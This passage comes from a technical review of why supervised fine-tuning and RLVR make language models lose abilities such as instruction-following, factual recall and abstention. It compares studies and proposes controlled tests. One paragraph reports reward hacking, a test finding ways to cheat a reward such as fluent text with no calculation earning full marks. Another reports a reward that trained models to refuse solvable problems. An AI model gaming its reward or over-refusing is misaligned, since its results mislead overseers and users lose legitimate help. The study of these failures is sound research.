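| SFT on 90% RLVR-trained model, 10% teacher | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| SFT on 70% RLVR-trained model, 30% teacher | 40.1 | – |

The base model averaged 33.8% and the reinforcement learning model 43.8%. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning with the right mixture and enough data. The evidence supports only the claim that it can generalise as well, because the 90/10 mixture's 0.6-point advantage is only one standard error. SFT on the teacher's responses alone, which is how developers usually distil, scored 7.1 points below reinforcement learning. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on the teacher's responses alone scored 2.8 points below reinforcement learning, and SFT on a half-and-half mixture matched it.

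One problem with using the matched comparison to judge the training methods is that the good SFT data came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT on that model's responses is distillation from a different teacher, so the student may have inherited the benefits of the teacher's reinforcement learning. The result shows that the SFT loss can pass those benefits on, but not that SFT could have produced them.

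The averages also include MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, where some SFT models scored below chance. Without these two tests, the base model averages 37.5% and the reinforcement learning model 44.7%. With one response per question, SFT on the teacher's responses averages 41.7% and SFT on the 70/30 mixture 44.5%. The gap between SFT on the teacher's responses and reinforcement learning shrinks from 9 points to 3, and the mixture nearly matches reinforcement learning without any extra data. Part of the apparent benefit of more data could therefore be that the model learns to finish its answers in a readable form. This remains a guess, because Hou and colleagues published only averages for the larger datasets.

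The twelve tests cover subjects such as science, planning, Chinese examinations and everyday physics, but none focuses on instruction-following, abstention or the recall of obscure facts. The study therefore doesn't show that the 27-point loss on IFEval would disappear if SFT used as many responses as reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have repeated the IFEval comparison with matched data.

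### Why a model's own responses may do less damage

If training on different responses with the same SFT loss gives different results, the source of the responses may matter more than the training objective. This is the on-policy account of forgetting, which holds that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities mainly because it trains on text sampled from the model itself.

A short calculation shows why that might be so. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability of giving response $y$ to some question, and let $p(S)$ be the total probability of its correct responses. Keeping only the correct ones and rescaling gives a new distribution, $q^*(y) = p(y)/p(S)$. For any other distribution $q$ that gives only correct responses,

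$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) - \log p(S)$$

The first term on the right is never negative and equals zero only when $q = q^*$. So filtering the model's own responses changes its outputs less than any other way of making it always correct on this question.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 20% of its attempts, by method B in 4% and by method C in 1%, and fails in the rest. If it keeps only its successful attempts, the result is a mixture of 80% A, 16% B and 4% C, with a KL divergence from the original model of $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.4$. Imitating a teacher that always uses method C also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards the 80/16/4 mixture in small steps, drawing new samples along the way, while SFT moves it towards whatever the teacher wrote.

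*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting by comparing reinforcement learning with SFT at similar levels of skill on a new task. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their performance on older benchmarks, including IFEval. How much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

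To separate the effect of the training data from that of the objective, the researchers also tested two other methods. The first was a simplified form of reinforcement learning that samples responses from the current model, reinforces successes and ignores failures. The second was SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of good and bad responses and makes the bad ones less likely. The first method forgot about as little as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Sampling from the current model, rather than penalising failures, therefore seems to protect old abilities.

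They also did the reverse in a small image-classification experiment, where they could calculate which correct labels would change the network least. The network forgot even less after SFT on those labels than after reinforcement learning. So the SFT loss isn't harmful in itself, at least in a network that small.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. The paper tested reinforcement learning without the KL penalty and with a different way of calculating advantages, and found that neither factor explained reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. SFT also caused less forgetting when the training responses came from a recent version of the model. Because they didn't have to come from the latest version, this training takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

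The results of Hou and colleagues fit the account. Changing the source of the responses from the teacher to the RLVR-trained model, with the same loss and number of responses, raised the average by 7.0 points, or about 12 standard errors.

The on-policy account explains why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting, but it doesn't imply that there will be none. R1-Zero lost 12.0 points on IFEval and DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1 on TriviaQA, although both trained only on their own rollouts. The formula suggests one reason. If a model solves a question in only 1% of its attempts, even filtering its own responses to keep the correct ones requires a divergence of 4.6, as large as that of the foreign method in the example. Hard questions can therefore force a large change even when a model trains on its own responses.

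A model can also lose a rare behaviour completely while drifting only slightly. If a model abstains in 5% of its responses, removing every abstention while keeping its other responses in the same proportions requires a KL divergence of only $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.05$. A low KL divergence after RLVR therefore doesn't show that the model still abstains, and checking that requires counting abstentions.

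### Matching by accuracy

Even with equal data, one method may teach the new task faster. If forgetting grows with training, the method that has taught more will appear to cause more forgetting. Comparing the models when they reach the same accuracy on the new task avoids this problem.

The easiest way to compare the two methods is to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot the old ability against the new one. The method with the higher curve loses less for the same gain. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the thinking SFT model and the reinforcement learning model are roughly matched, with 85.0% and 87.8% on MATH-500. The non-thinking model isn't matched with them, because it gained only 3 points on AIME 2024. It lost just as much on IFEval, so its loss was far larger relative to its gain in mathematics.

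Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, required their SFT and RLVR checkpoints to score within 3 percentage points of each other on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the SFT checkpoint solved 191 of 256 problems and the RLVR checkpoint solved 188, a difference of 1.2 points.

The match is less certain than it looks because, on 256 problems, the unpaired standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points. The true gap could easily exceed the 3-point limit. Without a paired analysis, confirming that the gap is below 3 points would take about 1,700 problems when the measured gap is near zero.

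More importantly, Zhou and colleagues trained the RLVR checkpoint from the SFT checkpoint, rather than training the two separately. SFT had already raised the score from 124 problems to 191. On their 350 problems from MATH, a harder test, both checkpoints solved 122. The scores matched because RLVR had hardly changed accuracy. They also found that SFT raised the average log-probability of the tokens they examined by 0.45, while RLVR left it unchanged. They interpret this as a difference between the two kinds of training, but one would also expect it if the second stage had taught the model very little.

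To match the two methods fairly by accuracy, researchers would start both runs from the base model and stop each one when it solves, say, 190 problems. The two methods will usually need different numbers of responses to get there, so researchers can't match that number too. They should match accuracy if they want to know which method does less damage for a given gain. If they want to know whether the training objective causes the damage, they should match the number of responses and let accuracy differ, or report both comparisons.

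### What to match

| What the two arms should share | What a mismatch could fake |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Damage from training that was already present at the start |
| Questions, including which ones the teacher or model could solve | An effect of the training method that really comes from subject or difficulty |
| Number of different responses per question | Poor generalisation that seems inherent to SFT |
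| Source of the responses | Harm from the SFT loss that really comes from another model's way of writing |
| Learning rates, each tuned over the same range | Greater drift and forgetting in the arm with the larger updates |
| Response length in training, and a token limit long enough for both | Lost ability that is really truncation or a long trace |
| Accuracy on the new task, when comparing costs | Greater forgetting in the arm that simply learned more |
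| Prompts, answer extraction and treatment of the trace | A collapse in knowledge or instruction-following that is really unreadable output |
| Number of training runs with different random seeds | A difference between methods that is really one lucky or unlucky run |

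## Changing only the distillation data

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and s1-32B, both in the MathIF ranking, are the same size, come from the same Qwen2.5 family and had SFT as their only reasoning training. Fu and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B obeyed every instruction on 42.62% of the problems and s1-32B on only 20.95%. Because both models were trained with SFT, the use of SFT can't explain this gap of 91 problems out of 420, or about 7 unpaired standard errors.

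Adding instructions to math problems also affected the two models differently. It lowered R1-Distill's share of correct solutions by 13.8 points and s1-32B's by 1.9, as expected if s1-32B mostly ignored the instructions. *s1* and *DeepSeek-R1* describe training sets that have little in common.

| | s1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model | Qwen2.5-32B, a base model |
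| Teacher | Google's Gemini Flash Thinking | R1's checkpoint after its first reinforcement learning stage, plus V3 for general samples |
| Number of samples | 1,000 | 804,745 |
| Content | Mostly mathematics and science questions | 395,285 mathematics, 211,129 coding, 20,519 science and logic, 177,812 general |
| Correct final answers | 53.6% | All reasoning samples that passed DeepSeek's checks |
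| Length | Selection favoured long traces | 5,355 tokens on average |

The starting checkpoints make the gap more surprising. s1-32B started from a chat model that scored 81.0% on IFEval, yet it ended up far behind a model that started without chat training.

### The same checkpoint with different data

Fu and colleagues' results also include a better-matched comparison, which they don't discuss. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 18,000 of QwQ-32B's mathematics traces, starting from the same two checkpoints that DeepSeek had used to build its two smallest distilled models.

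| Problems with every instruction obeyed, out of 420 | Before SFT | After SFT on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces | After SFT on DeepSeek's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 111 |

Scores from the two datasets differed by 4 standard errors for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one. With DeepSeek's data, SFT improved instruction-following. The 7B model followed more instructions than s1-32B, which is over four times its size.

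R1's training allows a similar comparison for factual recall. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* describes both of R1's rounds of SFT as fine-tuning V3-Base. If that is right, the cold-start model and the later checkpoint Dev3 were both fine-tuned from the same base model. The cold-start model was trained on only thousands of traces, while Dev3 was trained on the 800,000 mixed samples. Dev3 scored 7.1 points higher on SimpleQA (about 8 standard errors) and 6.4 points higher on IFEval.

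These comparisons rule out the starting checkpoint and the SFT loss as explanations, but the datasets still differ in several ways. Five of these differences are plausible causes, and each can be tested with a different single change.

| Possible cause | Single change that tests it | Ability scored in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain no instructions to follow | Swap some reasoning samples for the same number of instruction samples | Instruction-following, but with several changes at once |
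| The samples state facts the student doesn't know | Remove those samples, and in a control arm remove as many others | Factual recall, but without reasoning traces |
| The teacher | Have another teacher answer the same questions | Mathematics |
| The number of samples | Train on nested subsets of one dataset | Mathematics and science |
| The length of the traces | Keep the shortest or the longest correct response to each question | Mathematics, and instruction-following in one study |

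### Instructions in the data

DeepSeek's general samples include creative writing, translation, role-play and factual questions. For some of them, DeepSeek had V3 write a reasoning trace, starting with an analysis of what the user wants. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these traces help a model identify format constraints, but gives no score for the effect.

The general samples make up 22% of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens, because they are much shorter than the others, at 1,420 tokens on average. If they do explain the better scores, a small share of the training text was enough.

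DeepSeek links R1's IFEval result to the instruction data it added in the last SFT and reinforcement learning stages. That is plausible, but those stages also added a lot of other data. Covering more subjects doesn't seem to be enough to preserve instruction following. Huan and colleagues used SFT on 232,000 questions from many subjects, and this still cut their model's IFEval score by more than half.

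Testing this directly would take little compute with s1's data, which are public. According to *s1*, training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. A tester could replace 200 of the 1,000 traces with instruction samples, repeat the training and see how much of the 23-point loss on IFEval disappears. Replacing traces instead of adding samples keeps the dataset the same size.

Instruction samples might raise any model's score, so recovery alone wouldn't prove that leaving them out caused the loss. The tester should also train the original chat model on only the 200 instruction samples. If that model barely improves and the distilled one recovers, the samples are preserving an ability that distillation would otherwise damage.

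Training on instruction samples written by the starting model would test whether rehearsing an old ability preserves it. Samples from a stronger teacher could also teach new skills.

### Facts the student doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed in a controlled experiment that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse at recalling familiar ones. The experiment used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

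To find out which facts the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 random samples with each set. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data while keeping the number of training examples fixed.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at the best validation score, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but by 50 passes the unknown facts had done serious damage.

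| Accuracy on well-known test facts, % | Early stopping | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on well-known facts | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Trained only on unknown facts | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The top row shows that long training alone wasn't harmful. Let $k$ and $u$ be the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a share of the training set. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the following line to accuracy on the whole test:

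$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

The fit is only approximate. For a half-and-half dataset that the model has learned completely, the predicted accuracy is 36.4% and the measured accuracy was 38.8%. The effect also spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data, but it was less than half as large there ($-3.0$ instead of $-8.3$).

One remedy was to replace the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 38.8% to 61.8% after 50 passes, but the model attempted only 55.6% of the questions. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 61.2% to 21.2% and right answers from 38.8% to 34.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from abstaining on questions the model would have got wrong.

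#### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the mechanism. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known well.

| Accuracy, % | Known facts not used in training | New facts |
|---|---|---|
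| SFT on known facts only | 95.8 | – |
| SFT on known and new facts | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| The same, with self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on the untrained facts peaked at 93% and then fell by 15 points as the model learned new facts. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended 11 to 12 points below their versions trained only on known facts.

Self-distillation, the remedy in the bottom row, involves no outside teacher. The model trains for one pass on known facts, and a frozen copy of it then serves as a reference. Further training adds a penalty for moving away from that copy's output probabilities:

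$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\mathrm{copy}}\,\|\,P_\theta)$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{copy}}$ and $P_\theta$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2. Penalising changes in the weights left accuracy at 80.9%, so restricting the outputs was much more effective.

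Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the damage: training might teach the model to answer even when it doesn't know, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They invented up to a million places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", combining parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

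The model learned both kinds completely. Its score on real facts fell by 39 points after it learned a million realistic names, but by at most 4 after a million codes. Storage can't explain this difference, since both sets contained the same number of facts. With 10,000 names, the loss rose steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities, from 2.1 points at a similarity of 0.45 to 10.3 points at 0.71.

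They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each subject to a vector $u$ for each answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so the same lesson has little effect there. The formula predicts which names do more damage, but not how much.

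The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that training teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows. Random codes look nothing like real names, so the model could learn to invent countries for codes without changing how it treats cities. Kaplan and colleagues also count only errors on facts the model used to know, so their measure would not change if the model hallucinated more because it stopped abstaining on facts it had never known.

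They then tried a more realistic dataset of 15,000 Alpaca instruction examples. The model scored 79.5% on known facts after ordinary SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation. With 229 test questions, that gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, so the result is only suggestive.

#### Would the same happen with reasoning traces?

Neither study used reasoning traces or reasoning models. The number of passes over the training data also makes their results hard to extrapolate to DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained for two to three passes. PaLM 2-S showed little harm from unknown facts after 5 to 10 passes, but Qwen2.5-1.5B began to lose facts after one or two.

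DeepSeek trained models with different prior knowledge on the same 800,000 samples. V3-Base had probably already learned most of the facts in them, since the models that generated them had the same pretraining, and its SimpleQA score rose by 4.8 points. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the same data lowered the scores of the distilled Qwen 32B, Llama 8B and Llama 70B models by 2 to 5 points. These results would fit the idea that unfamiliar facts cause the decline, but the models also differed in size, family and earlier training.

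A proper test would first identify the factual claims in each trace and check whether the student already knows them. One copy of the student would then train on all the traces, a second on all but those containing unknown facts, and a third on all but an equal number of other traces, matched to the removed ones for subject and length. If only the second copy keeps its factual recall, the unknown facts are the cause. Checking 170 answers per claim takes a lot of compute, and facts are harder to pick out in traces than in quiz questions. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need changes for long text.

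### The teacher

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how to test one difference at a time. They had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answer the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only traces with correct answers, and trained four base models on each model's traces with the same settings.

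| Average on five mathematics tests, % | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

Models distilled from gpt-oss scored higher in 18 of 20 comparisons, each using one base model and one test, and tied in one. Longer training didn't close the gap, and neither did raising the token limit from 32,000 to 96,000 for the three models that could use it, so undertraining and truncation are unlikely explanations.

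R1's students also had a much lower training loss (0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6), so a student's fit to the traces is a poor guide to the teacher's quality. Li and colleagues attribute the low loss to a larger share of routine, easily predicted tokens in R1's traces.

Changing the teacher still changes many properties of the text, so the researchers looked for the one that mattered. They used a language model to label each reasoning step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new approach and 62.0% developed the current one. For gpt-oss, the shares were 22.5% and 74.6%. The students reproduced their teachers' patterns, and R1's students sometimes kept returning to approaches that had already failed.

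If many of R1's steps are redundant, deleting some should do little harm. Li and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the steps from every trace in both sets and retrained two of the base models. The models trained on gpt-oss's traces got clearly worse, while those trained on R1's barely changed and improved on some tests. This supports the idea that R1's traces contain more redundant steps, but it doesn't show that those steps caused the lower scores.

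A more direct test removed the R1 traces with the most branching words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 59.6% after training on the half of the traces with the fewest branching words and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Training on the traces with fewer branching words gave the higher score in all nine comparisons of this kind, though each result comes from one training run.

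These tests cover only mathematics, so they can't show which teacher does less damage to factual recall or instruction-following. Scoring the same eight students on SimpleQA and IFEval would show this without any new training.

For instruction-following, the closest comparison of teachers is between s1-32B and S1.1-32B, which s1's developers trained on the same 1,000 questions with new traces from R1. S1.1-32B scored 26 points below the starting model on IFEval in Huan and colleagues' tests, and s1-32B scored 23 points below it in Fu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because different groups measured the two losses, but R1's traces clearly didn't prevent the loss. The teacher alone is therefore unlikely to explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-32B follows instructions so much better than s1-32B.

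### The number and length of samples

s1-32B lost 23 points on IFEval after only 1,000 examples, so large datasets aren't necessary for severe damage. Small ones don't always cause it, either. LIMO-32B, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained on a very small set of traces, lost only 3 points.

*s1* reports that training on its full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000, but its tests cover only mathematics and science. To test the effect on other abilities, one could train on the full pool and on random subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 examples, with the smaller subset drawn from the larger. If each model makes the same number of passes over its data, the one trained on the full pool also gets 59 times as many weight updates as the one trained on 1,000 examples. Giving each model the same number of updates avoids this, but the model then sees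 each example in the smallest subset 59 times as often, which could cause the overfitting that made unknown facts harmful. Running both versions would separate the effect of more examples from that of more training.

Findings on trace length conflict even for reasoning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), reports that many studies favour longer traces, while another study found that accuracy peaks at a middle length that depends on the task and the model. Li and colleagues found that removing the longest 20% of R1's traces lowered the average mathematics score by 2.9 to 6.5 points. But the longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so the students also lost practice on those.

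Huan and colleagues avoided that problem by having one teacher answer the same questions with and without thinking. The student trained on thinking responses lost about as much as the other student on both IFEval and HEAD-QA, but switching thinking off also changes the style of a response. A cleaner test would sample many responses to each question with thinking on, then train one student on the shortest correct response and another on the longest.

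## Changing only the reward

When a model gets worse during RLVR, the cause may be the behaviour the reward reinforces, or it may be thousands of weight updates on mathematics problems, which could do harm under any reward. One way to separate the two is to do a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same algorithm and number of steps but a different reward. Another, which takes less compute, is to compare questions within a single run, some with answers that were rewarded and others that never appeared in training.

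| Control | What it changes | Result that points to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | The reward no longer depends on the response | The ability survives under the random reward |
| Altered reward | Responses that earned nothing before now earn credit | The ability survives or returns |
| Left-out questions | The model never trains on some questions | The damage appears only where responses earned rewards |

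### Random rewards

If the reward has nothing to do with the response, the updates cancel on average. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability of giving response $y$ to question $x$, and let $A$ be the advantage. When $A$ is independent of $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In practice the updates don't cancel exactly. Each one still moves the weights in some direction, and GRPO limits the size of each change by clipping, which can tilt the average.

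Random rewards are a useful control because they sometimes improve a model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) cites earlier work in which random rewards recovered most of the gain from RLVR on Qwen models. So a gain or loss after RLVR doesn't prove that the rewards caused it.

Their own experiment began with SFT that taught Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek about Greek questions. Afterward, the model often left out the answer line that the prompt asked for and sometimes leaked its answer into the reasoning trace. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it did so less than half the time. They then ran GRPO from this checkpoint four times, with a different reward each time but the same 2,000 prompts, seed and data order. The basic reward gave credit for a correct answer, the requested answer line and finishing within the token limit.

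| Share in % | Before | Random reward | Basic reward | Basic, plus matching the question's language | The same, plus obeying language instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line missing | 24.1 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer leaked into the trace | 3.53 | 3.61 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Greek trace for a Greek question | 97.98 | 98.06 | 98.22 | 98.02 | 98.27 |
| Obeys "reason in English" | 44.8 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 53.9 |

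Kirouane and Petrocheilos set their thresholds before training. The share of missing answer lines had to fall below 10%, leaks had to fall to 1.5% or less, and at least 97% of the traces had to stay in Greek. They also committed to withdrawing any result that the random-reward run matched. The basic reward met all three thresholds. But compliance with language instructions rose by only 9.1 points, short of the 15 they had required, and they reported this as a miss.

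The random reward changed almost nothing. It lowered the share of responses missing the answer line by 2.0 points, while the basic reward lowered it by 21.6. The 2.0-point drop is 2.4 unpaired standard errors, so the paper's claim that this run reproduced the baseline on every measure is slightly too strong. Each reward had only one run, and in the authors' earlier SFT experiments this share had ranged from 3% to 41% across random seeds. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the larger drop, since all three runs that rewarded the answer line ended below 6%.

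The most relevant result for regressions is that the model kept reasoning in Greek even when the reward ignored language, whereas R1-Zero sometimes switched languages mid-trace. But the Greek run used only 16,000 rollouts, compared with more than 5 million for R1-Zero, so it can't show that the model would keep reasoning in Greek with longer training. The paper calls the basic reward "accuracy-only", but that reward included the answer line, so no run shows how rewarding only correct answers would affect instruction-following.

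A random reward can also be a poor control because it may leave the model almost unchanged, making the run closer to no training than to training without a useful reward. Reporting the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint would show whether this happened. If the model hardly changed, a better control is to reward something learnable but irrelevant, such as ending each response with a fixed phrase. This moves the weights in a consistent direction, but not towards correct answers.

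Errors in the reward can also spoil a comparison. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried 28 ways of cheating their reward and found three that worked. One was to write fluent text with no calculation, which earned full marks. In a pilot run, the part of the reward that checked whether the model followed the instruction never received the instruction. It scored zero without warning, so the run tested a different reward from the one intended. They also found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off about 90% of responses, which left almost no credit for correctness.

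### Credit for saying "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) changed the reward to test whether RLVR removes abstentions. They trained four models for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO is based on. PPO uses a second model to predict the expected reward, so it doesn't need to compare several rollouts of one question.

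In the altered runs, they replaced some of the problems with versions that can't be solved. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. The reward was

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the problem is answerable and the answer is correct}\\ 1 & \text{if the problem is unanswerable and the model replies "I don't know"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The prompts told the model that it could reply "I don't know". The training set contained only answerable problems, so the model was never rewarded for that reply.

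Plain RLVR reduced refusals. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards, a fall of about 10 unpaired standard errors. The other models refused less often before training, so their rates could not fall as far. Averaged over the three unanswerable test sets, every model started with a refusal rate between 0 and 20%. Replacing 10% of the training problems increased refusals by far more than plain RLVR reduced them.

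| Unanswerable questions refused, %: plain RLVR → with 10% unanswerable problems | UMWP (mathematics) | SelfAware (general questions) | Song and colleagues' own test (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

This is good evidence that the reward controls abstention. Both versions trained for the same number of steps and shared 90% of their problems, so long training on mathematics doesn't remove refusals by itself. Reinforcement learning provides no example responses to copy, so the new problems taught the models to refuse by giving credit for refusals.

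The evidence that the plain reward caused the original drop is weaker. With the altered reward, three of the models ended up refusing far more often than they had before any training, so it did more than preserve their existing tendency to refuse. Song and colleagues had no random-reward run, so some of the fall from 30% to 8% may have come from training itself. The size of Llama's drop is also uncertain, because they report its average refusal rate after plain RLVR as 20 to 25% in the text but 0 to 1% in their table.

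#### Abstention, not knowledge

None of these tests measures whether a model has lost facts. SelfAware contains questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and the problems in the other two sets lack information needed to solve them. The reward has the same limit, because a model that refuses a difficult but answerable problem gets no reward, just as if it had guessed wrong. The model therefore learns to spot impossible questions, which is a different skill from recognising that it has forgotten a fact, such as somebody's birthday.

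Song and colleagues conclude from the SelfAware results that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. But they didn't test answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every question outside mathematics would also score close to 100% on SelfAware. Checking whether the models do this would only require running them on a test such as TriviaQA and counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

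The models still solved most of the answerable mathematics problems in GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88%, compared with 90% after plain RLVR. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85%, a small but real drop of almost 4 standard errors. Some of the drop may come from faulty training problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites by hand and judged only 87% correct, so the reward probably trained the models to refuse some problems they could have solved.

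#### Why the smallest model barely changed

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly refused more often when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but at 30% its average refusal rate jumped to about 90%. Song and colleagues don't explain this. A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose a model can't yet tell which problems are unanswerable. Let $u$ be their share and $p$ the model's accuracy on the others. Refusing every problem earns $u$ on average, and answering every problem earns $(1-u)\,p$, so refusing pays better only if

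$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

This threshold is 11% when 10% of the problems are unanswerable and 43% when 30% are. A model that solves 35% of the answerable problems would therefore lose reward by refusing every problem at the 10% level, but gain reward by doing so at the 30% level. A stronger model can notice when a problem is missing a condition and refuse only those problems, so making 10% of the problems unanswerable is enough.

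Refusals may also have been too rare for training to strengthen. Each step used about 1,000 problems with one rollout each, and about 100 of the problems were unanswerable. If the model refused one in a thousand of these, it would be rewarded for only about 20 refusals in the whole run. The small model also had a limit of 3,000 tokens, while the others had 8,000, so it had less room to discover that something was missing. Counting refusals in the saved rollouts, separately for answerable and unanswerable problems, would help distinguish these explanations.

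### False statements inside rewarded responses

A reward for the final answer also reinforces any false statement made along the way. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured whether models learn those statements. In their example, a model correctly names Mount Everest but places the mountain in Arizona in its trace.

They trained six open models, four from the Qwen3 family and two from the Olmo family, with GRPO on factual questions. One set came from TriviaQA and the other from QuALITY, a reading test. The models had studied the QuALITY stories in an extra round of pretraining and had to answer questions about them from memory. For each training question, GPT-4.1-mini took one false statement from a response whose final answer was correct and wrote a multiple-choice question with that statement as one of the four options.

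Let $a(M_j,h)$ be 1 if checkpoint $M_j$ picks the false statement $h$ and 0 if it picks something else. If $p(h)$ is the point in training at which the model produced the statement and $T$ is the last checkpoint, the memorization score is

$$m(h)=\frac{1}{T-p(h)}\sum_{j=p(h)+1}^{T}a(M_j,h)\;-\;a(M_{p(h)},h)$$

The score is the average rate at which the model picked the statement after earning a reward for it, minus the rate just before. Atmakuru and Goyal estimated it from the starting model and eight evenly spaced checkpoints. If a model produced a statement between the third and fourth checkpoints, rejected it at the third and picked it at two of the remaining five, the score is 0.4.

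They compared these statements with false statements from questions the models never trained on, and with false statements from responses that ended in a wrong answer. They also repeated the test with "none of the above" as an option. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Source of the false statement | Picks the statement: change in points (QuALITY / TriviaQA) | Picks "none of the above": change in points (QuALITY / TriviaQA) |
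|---|---|---|
| Responses with a correct final answer | +5.7 / +4.0 | −8.2 / −6.3 |
| Questions left out of training | +0.5 / −0.1 | +1.1 / −1.2 |
| Responses with a wrong final answer | −0.2 / −2.0 | +10.4 / +5.5 |

Across both datasets, models picked rewarded false statements 4.83 points more often than before, compared with 0.17 points for statements from left-out questions. All 12 scores for rewarded statements were above 3, and all 12 for left-out questions were below 1. This difference rules out a change that affects every question, such as the model becoming more confident in whatever it already tended to say.

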